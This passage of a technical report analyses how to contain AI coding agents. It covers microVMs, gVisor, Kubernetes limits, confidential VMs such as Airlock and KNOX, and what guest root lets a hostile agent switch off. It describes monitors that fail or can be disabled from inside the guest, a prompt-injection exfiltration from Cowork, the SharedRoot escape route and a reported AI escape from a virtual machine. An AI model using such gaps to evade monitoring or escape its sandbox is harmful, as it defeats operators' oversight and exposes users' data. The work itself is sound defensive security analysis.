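The team only recommends the other six. It advises operators to block reads outside the workspace and to sandbox the whole development environment and every program it starts. It also advises them to run the sandbox on a separate kernel, ask the user again each time an action would break the isolation rules, and supply secrets for one task at a time through a mechanism the agent can't read. The sixth is the regular rebuilding already described.

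So the guidance only recommends separate-kernel virtualization, which the reference design requires. The two documents cover different situations, which probably explains most of the difference. The Red Team chose its mandatory controls to stop the simple attacks it had seen in practice, and an attacker who finds an open network connection and a writable startup file doesn't need a kernel flaw. An escape on a developer's laptop exposes one person's data, whereas an escape on a shared server can expose many people's. The guidance still warns that a kernel flaw can give an attacker full control of the host, and it ranks a full virtual machine above gVisor, and gVisor above a shared kernel.

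Two of the mandatory controls are compatible with giving the agent root access in the guest. An operator can filter the network from outside the guest. Blocking writes outside the workspace is meant to protect the developer's real files, and a virtual machine that shares only the project folder already does that, even if the agent can write anywhere in its own disposable system. The configuration files are harder to protect because they often sit in the folder the agent has to edit.

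The later post, from July 2026, lists controls in rough order of importance. The first is limiting who may use the agent. The second is a sandbox for running commands, which can be a Docker container, OpenShell or a virtual machine, as long as the operator hardens it against escape. The third is egress control. Where an operator had set this up well, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

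### A hardened sandbox on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for AI agents that manage these clusters. The layers cover identity, authorization, isolation of running code, the network, tools, data and secrets, and monitoring. The framework assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, but that the cluster's control plane, the host kernel and the programs that apply the policies can be trusted.

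When the agent writes a script, the script runs in a separate sandbox for that session, on gVisor or in a small virtual machine. The example configuration is much stricter than Docker's:

| Setting | What it prevents | Agent work it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-root user | Changing files and processes that belong to root | Installing system packages; running software that expects root |
| No privilege escalation | Becoming root through sudo or a similar program | Any setup script that calls sudo |
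| Read-only root filesystem | Replacing system programs or hiding malware among them | Installing system software; tools that write temporary files outside the workspace |
| All capabilities dropped (the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority) | Mounting disks, changing network settings and other actions that need only part of root's authority | Running containers inside the sandbox in the usual way; some network debugging |
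| No service-account token (the login that Kubernetes gives programs by default) | Stealing access to the cluster | Scripts that query or change the cluster directly |
| One processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of working storage | Starving other guests of resources | Large builds; test databases; projects with many dependencies |
| Normally no connections to the outside | Fetching more malware; sending data out | Downloading packages; reading documentation online |

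The last column mostly follows from how Linux and Kubernetes work. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that blocking the network breaks tools that fetch documentation, but measured neither the protection nor the disruption.

These restrictions suit a short diagnostic script, but a coding agent working under them would struggle to build an unfamiliar project. The operator could include compilers and common libraries in the image, and the agent could install some language packages in its workspace if it had access to a mirror. But then someone has to predict what each project will need and update the image whenever the prediction is wrong.

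The settings also differ in how much they add once the guest has its own kernel. Podala Narasimha works through an example attack in which a malicious script looks for a token and then tries to exploit the kernel. The protection comes from the token's absence, the separate kernel, the blocked network and a monitoring program. The non-root account, read-only filesystem and dropped capabilities, which interfere most with ordinary development, play no part in the example. These three settings could still help if root makes an escape easier, and they matter more in a plain container.

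Some vendors restrict the guest even inside a microVM. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access* describes brood-box, an open-source tool that drops most capabilities, tightens the guest kernel's settings and stops programs from gaining new privileges. Stacklok adds these restrictions because any layer might fail.

However, the product's most useful protections work from the host. When it copies a project into the guest, it leaves out files that match any of more than 30 patterns for secrets. It also stops the guest before the developer reviews the changes, so the agent can't alter a file during the review. Stacklok also says that the agent can't send data to unknown addresses, but this is true only for users who choose a stricter network profile, because the default one permits all outgoing traffic.

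### What the host can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records which programs run, which files they touch and where they connect, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like an attack. EDR on the host can't monitor this activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic reports that Cowork's virtual machine appears to EDR on the host as a single opaque process, and that customers' security teams asked why they could not see inside.

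Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that EDR can't observe cloud sessions either, because they run on Anthropic's machines. *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper*, a detection rule from the security company Elastic, also notes that host EDR can't inspect the virtual machine by default. Cowork is not unusual in this respect. An older preview edition of Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* says that the company's own security product for containers could not assess containers running in separate virtual machines.

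The operator therefore can no longer see what happens in the guest, where hostile code is most likely to run. One remedy is to send records out of the guest. Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's events, which it lists as prompts, model responses, API requests, tool use and errors. Cowork exports nothing until an administrator sets up a destination, according to Anthropic's instructions. In June 2026 Anthropic still told customers that Cowork's activity did not appear in its audit logs or its Compliance API, an interface for retrieving records. By October the Compliance API included Cowork's activity.

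Anthropic's engineers concede that retrieving logs afterwards "is not the same as live monitoring". Such logs also record mainly what the agent did, so they would show the command that installed a malicious package but not necessarily what the package did next. If an attacker steers the agent into sending data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

The sandbox software can also report on the guest. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes how gVisor sends a record of the guest's system calls to a monitoring process outside the sandbox. An intruder with root in the guest has no direct control over that process.

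Someone has to maintain the connection between the sandbox and the monitor, though. InfoQ (2022) reports that Falco, an open-source tool that monitors the host kernel, originally could not detect system calls inside gVisor. Engineers from Google and the security company Sysdig connected the two in 2022. Falco's developers removed that connection in version 0.44.0, in May 2026.

This creates a problem for the Kubernetes framework. It runs generated code in gVisor or a virtual machine, then relies on a monitor in the host kernel to kill any process that tries to open a token file. If the sandbox's own kernel handles the request, the host's monitor probably won't detect it, so one of the protections in the worked attack may not work. The cluster would still be protected because the sandbox contains no token.

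NVIDIA's design runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software inside each virtual machine and also collects records outside it. Software in the guest can monitor individual programs and files, but an intruder with root can stop it or falsify its reports. This may be the best practical reason to withhold root from an agent. In a permissive guest, hostile code can interfere with the monitor from the start. If the code starts without root, it has to do something unusual to get it, and the monitor has a chance to report the attempt before the intruder can interfere.

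### What restrictions cost, and who can switch them off

Restrictions inside the guest are hardest to apply to the commands a coding agent needs most. The Red Team points out in its July post that ordinary development requires commands such as pytest, which runs a project's tests, and npm install, which downloads packages. Either can run any code if an attacker influences it. A list of permitted commands has to include them for the agent to do its job, but then it offers little protection. The team still advises avoiding command-line tools wherever possible, which may be reasonable for an assistant that answers questions but would disable most coding agents.

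The other objection is that an operator may rely on a control that the agent can switch off. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* agrees that a control is not effective if the agent can decline to use it.

File permissions and in-guest monitoring can be relied on only until the attacker gets root. An operator who gives the agent root should therefore rely only on controls outside the guest to stop attacks, and treat those inside it as protection against accidents.

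NVIDIA matches its requirements to the stakes. For pre-release coding with disposable data, it calls for withholding production credentials, restricting the network and recording the session. This is close to Docker's approach, although NVIDIA would still run the agent in OpenShell without root. For agents that change production systems, it adds access limited to the task, independent checks and human approval of high-impact actions. The case for restricting the guest is strong for these production agents, because their permitted access is itself valuable. It is much weaker for a guest that the operator deletes after one task, especially if the restrictions would stop the agent from building the project.

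## The case for not relying on the host

Docker's permissive guest and NVIDIA's restricted one both depend on the host being secure. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can normally read every guest's memory. If the network rules, credential proxy and logs are on the same machine, the intruder can also change the rules, take secrets from the proxy and edit the logs. A third view is that compromising one machine shouldn't give an intruder all of this access, so some protections should be kept where a compromised host can't alter them.

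Escapes have also become more plausible. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine, but not out of Firecracker, in the same test. In the expected-loss formula, hardening the host lowers e, the chance that a hostile session reaches the host. The third view is to treat e as unknown and lower Lh, the loss if a session does reach it.

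### How a confidential VM works

A confidential VM takes away the hypervisor's access to the guest's memory. Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own version, and the steps are similar in all of them:

1. **Loading.** The host sets aside memory and loads the guest's kernel into it. Trusted firmware, which is separate from the hypervisor, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the starting contents.
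2. **Locking.** The processor and firmware now keep the host out of that memory. The processor also encrypts the data it stores there, with a key that the host's software can't read.
3. **Attestation.** The guest's owner sends it a fresh random number. The guest passes this to the firmware or processor, which returns a signed statement containing the number and the hash.
4. **Checking.** The owner confirms that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the number is the new one and that the hash matches the expected software. Only then does the owner send any secrets.

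Attestation proves which software started. It doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws, or that nobody has taken it over since.

The host still decides how much memory and processor time the guest gets, and it can delay or stop the guest. It often supplies the disk too, and it can give the guest an old copy of the guest's own data unless the guest has extra protection. Side channels and physical attacks on the memory modules also remain risks. For an agent sandbox, the host's power to stop the guest is mostly welcome, because the operator needs a kill switch.

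Putting only the agent in a confidential VM would do little to contain it. A confidential VM protects its contents from the outside, so it would shield a hostile agent from the operator and make the agent harder to monitor. The program that enforces the rules on the agent needs this protection more. But if that program runs in the same confidential VM as the agent, an agent that gains guest root could control it.

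### Airlock: enforcement in its own confidential VM

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two confidential VMs for each agent. The agent and its tools run in the workload VM. The Airlock VM holds the rules, the credentials and the program that applies them. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, adapted that program from NVIDIA's OpenShell.

The workload VM has no usable network card or disk of its own. When the agent opens a connection, the request goes to the Airlock VM, which checks the destination against the user's policy and makes the connection itself. The Airlock VM is also the credential proxy, and the agent holds only fake credentials. The Airlock VM also owns the disk and checks the file requests that reach it, including those from the workload's kernel.

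In an ordinary virtual machine, this traffic would pass through devices the host emulates. Airlock instead uses a region of memory that only the two VMs can reach. Before opening this region, the firmware checks that each VM's policy names the other, then removes any memory the workload shares with the host. Neither the workload nor the host can change these policies later. The firmware also signals one VM when the other has sent data. The host still supplies memory and processor time but no longer handles the data.

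The Airlock VM also sends its log to an append-only ledger on another system. It holds back each new HTTPS connection until the ledger has stored a record of it, and sends file-access records every two seconds by default. An intruder who took over the Airlock VM could falsify new entries and delete the last few seconds of file-access records before they were sent, but couldn't rewrite what the ledger already held.

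The threat model assumes that the attacker controls the agent and the workload's kernel, and that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be helping the attacker. The design trusts the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock VM. The threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and misuse of services that the policy permits, so an agent could still send source code to an approved address.

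Airlock controls the workload's own requests, but an intruder on the host may have another route to the network. The prototype gives the Airlock VM control of the machine's network card, and a compromised host could presumably shut that VM down and take the card back. Abdollahi and colleagues plan for an agent that gets around the Airlock VM, but they promise only that it won't have the user's credentials. They also acknowledge that a workload could leak data to a cooperating host through timing or the few device registers that the host still emulates. So Airlock protects secrets and records from a compromised host more convincingly than it confines an agent that has taken over the host.

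The trusted computing base isn't tiny either. The changes come to about 12,600 lines of code, of which only 629 are in the firmware, but the Airlock VM also contains a full Linux kernel. By default, that kernel processes the workload's network messages directly. A flaw there could let the agent into the Airlock VM without help from the host.

No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale when the researchers built Airlock. They checked that it worked in an emulator and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the missing features in software. The agent, OpenClaw, did 12 benchmark tasks six times in each configuration:

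| Average per task | Everything in one confidential VM | Airlock | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% |
| Total time with the external ledger | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | 11% |
| Local work only | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% |

The total rises only slightly because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model. A coding agent that compiles a large project does much more local work, so its overhead would probably be closer to the last row. The small differences are also noisy. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps.

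Some operations slowed down much more. Bulk transfers between the two VMs ran 51–70% slower than transfers within one VM. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but small writes that a program forces to disk one at a time took 2.5 times as long, which matters for databases. The Airlock VM also took a third of the board's memory and processor budget. That is far more than Firecracker adds to a guest, although an operator with larger machines could give the Airlock VM a smaller share.

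Airlock may run faster on real hardware, as Abdollahi and colleagues expect. The argument that it is secure is based on its design, and nobody has yet tested that argument on a real processor. Moving Airlock to Intel or AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation.

### KNOX: evidence for a regulator

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) also uses confidential VMs, but for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled environments in which the European Union's AI Act provides for testing AI systems before release. It is designed to let a developer prove to several regulators how a model behaved without showing them its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It also protects the weights and the evidence from the server's operating system and hypervisor.

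A planning model first turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected tool calls. A monitor then blocks any call that differs from the list and records each decision in a hash chain. One attestation covers the whole chain, so a regulator can detect a missing or altered entry.

KNOX assumes a much weaker attacker inside the guest than Airlock does. It assumes that the attacker can only plant instructions in outside content that the agent reads, and that the models come from trusted public sources. The planner, agent and monitor share one confidential VM, an arrangement Airlock avoids. An agent with guest root could probably defeat the monitor.

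Within those assumptions, the monitor blocked every unauthorized tool call in tests with simulated tools. It stopped only 74% of unauthorized system-call attempts, but filters in the guest kernel stopped the rest. The attestation doesn't directly prove that those filters were in place, a gap that Duddu and colleagues leave for future work. Another language model judges compliance with privacy law, and with one of the three agents tested, it caught only 81.8% of the prohibited disclosures.

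KNOX adds less than 1% to the running time, on top of the overhead of under 7% that earlier studies found for running models in this kind of protected environment. Its fixed list of calls would suit most coding agents poorly, because they choose each command after seeing the result of the last.

### Separate machines

A simpler way to limit the damage is to give a hostile workload its own computer. The workload then shares no processor or memory with anyone else, and if it escapes the guest, it reaches a machine with no other customers on it.

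Rutkowska (2014), in *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation*, argued that this protection is weaker than it looks. Her main example was Tor, software that hides a user's location by relaying traffic through other computers. Some users ran Tor on one machine and their web browser on another, so that an attack on the browser would not expose Tor. But the machines still had to communicate, so each exposed its network drivers and the programs that configure its connection. Copying files on USB devices exposed another large body of code. The Tor machine was therefore no safer than the networking software it exposed to the browser machine.

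Virtual machines on one computer can use a much narrower connection. Qubes puts the Wi-Fi drivers in their own guest. Other guests exchange data with it through shared memory, so they don't need those drivers or the usual configuration programs. Rutkowska concluded that security depends on the complexity of the interfaces between the parts. She added that covert channels, hidden ways for two compromised systems to pass data, exist between networked machines too. Separate hardware doesn't rule out side channels either, and she cited research on the sounds computers make. Separate machines also cost more, so people tend to reuse them for several purposes and lose some of the separation.

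She said her ranking of the risks came from experience and intuition, and at the time she called attacks on the hypervisor itself "very difficult". The Trail of Bits result weakens that part of the argument, at least for general-purpose hypervisors. She had already identified the extra software around a hypervisor, such as QEMU, as the easier target.

A coding agent usually needs a network connection to reach the package mirror and the language model, even when it shares a host. Moving it to a separate machine therefore adds less new exposure than in the Tor example, and removes the shared hypervisor. Rutkowska's point about interfaces still applies to that connection. In the Hugging Face case, for instance, more hardware behind the same open connections wouldn't have helped.

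An operator should still run the agent in a microVM on the dedicated machine. Without one, an intruder who gained root in the agent's environment would have root on the machine itself and might alter its firmware. Reinstalling the operating system would not undo that change, so the operator would have trouble returning the machine to a clean state for the next job.

### Rules on a network processor

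Network rules can also run outside the host's operating system. A network processor, which NVIDIA calls a DPU (data processing unit), is a separate computer attached to a server to handle its traffic. If the host's software can't reconfigure this processor, the same limits on outbound traffic still apply after an intruder takes over the host.

*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a product of this type, unrelated to gVisor's Sentry. NVIDIA's Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 network processor on the server's only path to the language model. A gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules, while another program inspects the memory in which the agent runs. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. Cutting the path to the model should stop the agent from choosing new commands, but programs it has already started could keep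 running.

NVIDIA also claims that the processor can enforce network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits per second, so speed may be less of a problem than it is for Airlock. But Sentry requires supported hardware, as Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") points out that the same company supplies both the computer and the system that monitors it, and says it is an open question whether Sentry can reliably catch all unwanted behaviour.

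By Rutkowska's standard, the complexity of the checks matters a great deal. A short list of permitted addresses exposes little code to a hostile host, while a gateway that decrypts and interprets every request exposes much more. The gateway is also a valuable target because it handles the decrypted traffic. The list doesn't need a special processor, since an ordinary firewall on another machine can enforce it.

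Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's checks to a network processor as well. The operator would still have to ensure that the workload had no other way out. Sentry's memory inspection might be harder to combine with confidential VMs, which exist to keep outsiders from reading a guest's memory.

### Which workloads justify the cost

Each arrangement protects something different after the host has fallen:

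| Arrangement | What should still hold | What the intruder may still reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, secrets and logs on the host | Nothing | Everything on the host | None beyond the host |
| Airlock | Credentials, earlier log entries, rules on the workload's own requests | Other guests without similar protection; the host's own network access | Slower tasks; a second VM; new processors |
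| Dedicated machine | Other machines, if the network between them is secure | Everything on that machine | A whole computer per workload |
| Network processor | Rules on traffic that passes through it | Other guests and any secrets on the host | Special hardware |

Suppose a dedicated machine cuts Lh from $5 million to $50,000. With the worked example's illustrative figures, it would save $49.50 per session behind the weaker boundary, where one hostile session in 1,000 escapes, but only about 50 cents behind the strong boundary. That may not cover the cost of the idle hardware.

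If a developer earning $60 an hour waited throughout an hour-long session, Airlock's 11% delay would cost about $6.50. That is far more than the 50-cent host loss behind the strong boundary. Behind the weaker boundary, Airlock would have to prevent about 13% of the $50 host loss to pay for itself. If the agent works unattended, the delay uses only machine time.

For routine coding jobs on disposable copies, most operators can get much of the benefit by keeping the credential proxy, the logs and the egress control on a different machine from the guests. This requires no new processor, and it leaves far less worth stealing on a compromised host. Operators still have to secure the connections between the machines, or an intruder on the host can use them to reach the other machines.

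Confidential VMs are easier to justify when customers can't trust whoever runs the host. NVIDIA recommends them for regulated industries and for clouds that must remain under national control. It also recommends them as extra protection for neighbouring guests after an escape. A hospital that rents servers, for example, may accept a slower agent if the provider can't read patient records. The hospital would still need egress control, because encrypted memory doesn't stop the agent from sending the records out.

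The case for dedicated machines and separate network enforcement is strongest for models with serious hacking ability, especially during training and testing, when the developer doesn't yet know what they will do. OpenAI says that higher security standards for the environments where it trains and evaluates its models have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though this describes a whole programme of work and doesn't show what any one measure costs. Even so, a developer working with such a model can't safely assume the one-in-100,000 escape rate from the worked example.

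## Whether administrator rights inside the guest help an attacker

Docker lets its agents become root in the guest and NVIDIA doesn't, although both companies plan for an agent that turns hostile. Guest root could help such an agent in two ways, which people often confuse when they argue about it. It could let the agent switch off the rules that limit it, depending on where the operator enforces them, which the operator can check. It could also make an escape through the hypervisor more likely, but that is a question of probability and much harder to settle.

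### Rules that root can switch off

Any rule that the guest enforces on itself holds only while the agent lacks root, because root can change the guest's firewall, stop other programs and usually load new code into the guest's kernel.

ccvm, a tool that runs Claude Code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, gives the agent sudo and unrestricted network access by default. Its *Threat model & scope* warns that an agent misled by prompt injection could read the whole project and send it anywhere. A user can restrict the agent to a list of permitted destinations, but the guest itself enforces the list, so ccvm withdraws sudo whenever the list is in use.

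Withdrawing sudo was not enough to deny the agent root access. Some ccvm guests use the Nix package manager, which treated the agent as a trusted user. An audit found that this status was equivalent to root and would have let the agent remove the network rules, so ccvm now withdraws it too. Other common permissions have the same effect. An agent that can control a Docker Engine in the guest can normally use it to reach every file there, so an operator who lets an agent build containers in the usual way is probably giving it guest root, even if it runs under an ordinary account.

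The ccvm developers also say that defending the host against a malicious guest kernel is out of scope. But the default settings give the agent sudo, which usually lets it alter the kernel it runs on. The virtual machine may well still contain the agent, but the developers don't promise that it will.

Cowork sessions in Anthropic's cloud are limited to a similar list of destinations, enforced from outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, all traffic leaves through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. An agent with root could rewrite the guest's firewall and still reach only the same addresses. Tokens for connectors, the links to a user's other services, never enter the sandbox. Root would expose only the current session's tokens, which expire within hours.

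Microsoft says it rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent on this principle. The agent stays "fully capable" inside its environment, while a layer outside the environment controls what it can reach and when a person has to approve something.

### What survives root in Cowork

By Anthropic's count, the version of Cowork that runs on a user's own computer has six main isolation mechanisms. Two would still work if an attacker gained root inside the guest, and the guest enforces the other four.

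Claude Cowork fits this description fairly well, according to *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis by Pluto Security. The guest had no firewall rules, and its main service ran as root with several protective settings turned off. A proxy on the host enforced the list of permitted domains. But the limits on system calls and the separate account for each session depend on the guest, so an agent with root could get around them.

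Sources disagree about whether another check runs inside the guest. After an attacker got Cowork to send a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, Anthropic added a proxy that allows requests to the Anthropic API only if they carry the session's token. Anthropic says the proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the company's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from others. Pluto Security places the proxy on the host, perhaps because the firm examined a different version. If Anthropic's description is right, an agent with root could probably bypass the proxy, making the original leak possible again.

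The limit on which files the agent could reach also depended on the guest. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw called SharedRoot in July 2026. Cowork shared the Mac's whole disk with the guest but let only root see it, so an agent that gained guest root could read and change the user's files across the Mac. Anthropic closed the report as informative and issued no fix, although newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem.

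Root access in the guest was therefore decisive, though the hypervisor did not fail. Anthropic had described the guest as having access to only the chosen workspace and a settings folder. The researchers say this was true for the agent's ordinary account but not for root. They recommend sharing only the connected folders, which they say would leave even full guest root with "nothing to land on", or at least making the shared disk read-only.

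The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* repeats the researchers' figure of roughly 500,000 exposed Mac users. These are people running local sessions, and neither report describes an attack on any of them. The number should be falling, because on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans only tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026 still run locally.

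An operator can look for this kind of mistake by logging in to a test guest as root and listing every file, address and service within reach. The results for the systems described here would look roughly like this:

| Rule | Where it is enforced | What guest root changes |
|---|---|---|
| ccvm: permitted destinations | In the guest | The agent can remove the list |
| Local Cowork: system-call limits and separate accounts | In the guest | The agent can get around both |
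| Local Cowork: connected folders only | In the guest, according to Accomplish AI | The agent can reach the user's other files |
| Local Cowork: session's own token only | In the guest, according to Anthropic; on the host, according to Pluto Security | If in the guest, the agent can probably bypass it |
| Local Cowork: permitted domains | On the host, according to Pluto Security | Nothing |
| Cloud Cowork: permitted destinations | In a proxy outside the guest | Nothing |
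| Cloud Cowork: connector tokens | On Anthropic's servers | Nothing |

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a project published in March 2026, offers a scale for such comparisons. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains how the taxonomy scores strength of enforcement. A protection scores 0 if nothing enforces it and 1 if the agent can ignore it. It scores 2 if software enforces it and only an operator can change it, and 3 if a kernel enforces it irreversibly. The top score, 4, means that the thing being protected isn't in the sandbox, as with the connector tokens in the cloud sessions.

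On this scale, ccvm's list of destinations would probably score at least 2 against an ordinary account, but only 1 against root. Under the taxonomy, a sandbox addresses data theft only if its protections for files, network and credentials all score at least 2. If the agent had root, ccvm would therefore fail this requirement because of its network score, whatever its other scores.

The scale in georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy* can mislead if the guest has its own kernel. It describes level 3 as enforcement that a process can't undo, but an agent with guest root may be able to start a new process without the restriction, or change the kernel that applies it. A proxy outside the guest would be unaffected, yet it scores only 2. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose kernel enforces the rule. TechRadar also notes that the project inferred nearly all its product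 scores from documentation instead of testing the products.

A rule enforced outside the guest is still weak if the agent can get exceptions to it. In Claude Code's sandbox, a privileged process outside decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user's approval, can lead that process to run a command without them. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in the guest and had no outside process that could grant an exception.

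Anthropic later moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, because any failure while the machine was starting had made Cowork unusable. In local sessions, that program now reads and writes connected folders directly on the user's computer, subject to the application's permission checks. Withholding root in the guest doesn't restrict this access, because it doesn't pass through the guest.

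### Whether root makes a hypervisor escape more likely

In the expected-loss formula, e is the chance that a hostile session reaches the host. For an escape through the hypervisor, it has two factors:

e = r × h

Here h is the chance that the attacker could break the hypervisor if it had guest root. The other factor, r, is the chance that an attacker who could do this can also get root when the operator withholds it. If the operator grants root, r is 1 and e equals h.

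Take h = 0.00001, or one hostile session in 100,000. If r is 0.1, withholding root cuts the risk tenfold, to one in a million. If r is 0.95, it cuts the risk by only 5%. On the shared server in the earlier example, where 1% of sessions turn hostile and an escape costs $5 million, withholding root would save these amounts per session:

| r | Saving behind the strong boundary (h = 0.00001) | Saving behind the weaker boundary (h = 0.001) |
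|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.45 | $45 |
| 0.5 | $0.25 | $25 |
| 0.95 | $0.025 | $2.50 |
| 0.99 | $0.005 | $0.50 |

If withholding root costs $1 per session, as before, it is worth the cost behind the weaker boundary whenever r is below 0.98, but never behind the strong one. The Qubes argument amounts to a claim that r is close to 1.

The formula assumes that every attack on the hypervisor requires guest root. If only a share s of them does, the chance of an escape becomes:

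e = h × (1 − s + s × r)

If s is 0.5 and r is 0.1, withholding root cuts the risk by 45% instead of 90%, because half the attacks work from an ordinary account.

There is some reason to think that a large share of attacks on the host need root in the guest. Rutkowska concedes, in a comment that Qubes OS reproduces, that attacks on the hypervisor or its supporting programs would most likely need it. Root also gives an attacker more control over virtual devices. An ordinary program usually reaches an emulated disk or network card through the guest's kernel, which controls what the device receives. An attacker with root can replace that kernel code and send malformed requests directly. But ordinary programs can exploit some flaws, including many side channels in the processor.

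Security notices for hypervisors can help an operator judge whether an attack requires administrator rights, since they often list the rights an attacker needs in the guest. They give much less information about how hard it would be to get those rights on a particular guest.

The evidence for a high r comes mostly from the judgment of experienced people, including Rutkowska. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI takes a similar view. "You're structurally one bug behind, all the time," he told The Hacker News, explaining that at any given moment a guest is probably exposed to at least one flaw that gives root, because the fix either doesn't exist yet or hasn't reached the guest's image.

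Yomtov was talking about an ordinary Linux guest with many kernel features available to unprivileged users. An operator can lower r by removing features the agent doesn't need and by updating the image quickly, and his company recommends several such restrictions. A small guest kernel that does one job should be harder to take over than the general-purpose kernel a coding agent usually needs. But r applies only to attackers who can already break a hypervisor, and most of them would presumably find the guest's kernel easier to break.

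An attacker could instead copy a hypervisor attack that someone else developed. Such an attacker might have little skill, which would lower r, but could also copy a method of becoming root. In that case r depends mainly on how long the operator takes to fix known flaws.

Monitoring inside the guest can also lower r. Suppose r is 0.95 without monitoring. If the monitor detects 30% of attempts to become root and the control plane stops the guest in time, the effective r falls to about 0.67, and the saving with the weaker boundary rises from $2.50 to nearly $17 per session. This works only if the control plane acts automatically, because an attacker with both methods ready might need only seconds between becoming root and attacking the hypervisor.

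In a plain container, which shares the host's kernel, a kernel flaw that would give an attacker only guest root in a microVM may give control of the host. Root inside the container can also expose more of that kernel to the agent, depending on which of root's powers the operator leaves in place. The case for withholding root is therefore much stronger in a container than in a microVM.

### Mistakes that only root can exploit

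SharedRoot doesn't fit e = r × h, because the attacker didn't have to break the hypervisor. A fuller formula adds this kind of route:

e ≈ r × h + q × m

Here m is the chance that the operator has mistakenly left open a way to the host that only guest root can use, and q is the chance that a hostile session gets root when the operator withholds it. Probably q is lower than r, because q covers every hostile session, including those run by attackers with no special skill.

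Suppose a new desktop sandbox has a 2% chance of containing such a mistake, and a hostile session that isn't given root has a one in five chance of gaining it. If 1% of sessions are hostile and $50,000 is at stake on a laptop, the expected loss from the mistake is $10 per session if the agent has root and $2 if it doesn't. Withholding root saves $8 per session and costs $1. The expected loss through a strong hypervisor would be half a cent.

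These figures are invented, but Anthropic gives some reason to take m seriously. Across its products, the hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filters have been dependable, and the part that failed was an allowlist proxy that its own engineers had built. A mistake of this sort is also present in every session with the same version.

This is the best argument for withholding root even behind a good hypervisor, and the Qubes argument doesn't rebut it, because an attacker who can use a badly configured file share may be nowhere near able to break Xen. However, the operator can also reduce m directly by examining a test guest as root. That takes a few hours for each version, whereas withholding root is an inconvenience in every session. A team with a new, custom-built sandbox would be wise to do both. It can reconsider withholding root once outsiders have attacked the sandbox for a while without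 finding a route that needs root.

A guest can also allow root only with approval or only during setup. Qubes OS points users to a community guide for making dom0 ask for approval whenever a program in a qube requests root, but warns them not to rely on it for extra security. For an unattended agent, the control plane could run the setup commands as root and withdraw root before the model starts reading outside material. A malicious package could still attack during setup, and the agent would have to ask for a new guest if it later needed another system package. That might be a minor inconvenience for projects whose requirements rarely change.

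### Measurements that would settle the question

Testers could measure r with far fewer trials than e, because they can give the attacker the rare ability to break the hypervisor instead of waiting for it to occur. They would build a guest on a hypervisor with a known flaw and give the attacker an exploit that works with root. They would then start the attacker from an ordinary account and record how often it escaped.

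If r is near 0.95, about 70 independent trials would be enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Deciding whether it is above or below 0.98 would take several hundred. Repeated runs of one model against one image aren't fully independent, since they may all find the same flaw, so the testers would need to vary the model and the image. They should also include guests with current updates and guests that are several weeks behind on updates.

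To estimate s, researchers could sort the known flaws in one hypervisor by the guest rights that each attack requires. They should count only flaws in features that the operator uses, because Firecracker, for example, lacks many of QEMU's devices. Operators could use their own update records to estimate a lower bound on r. If an image was exposed to a publicly known root flaw on 200 days of the year, r is at least about 0.55 for an attacker who strikes on a random day with a working exploit for each flaw.

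Reports of real escapes would help most with q and m if they stated which account the agent started with, whether it became root, how long that took, and whether the escape required root. Accomplish AI's account of SharedRoot covers most of this, but it describes a demonstration by skilled researchers, so it can't show how often an ordinary hostile session would succeed.

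## How the host is hardened and how far its boundary holds

Withholding root makes some attacks on the host harder, but an operator can also remove the weaknesses those attacks exploit. In the formula for e, hardening the host lowers h, the chance that an attacker with guest root could break the hypervisor. It also lowers m, the chance that a mistake has left some other way out of the sandbox.

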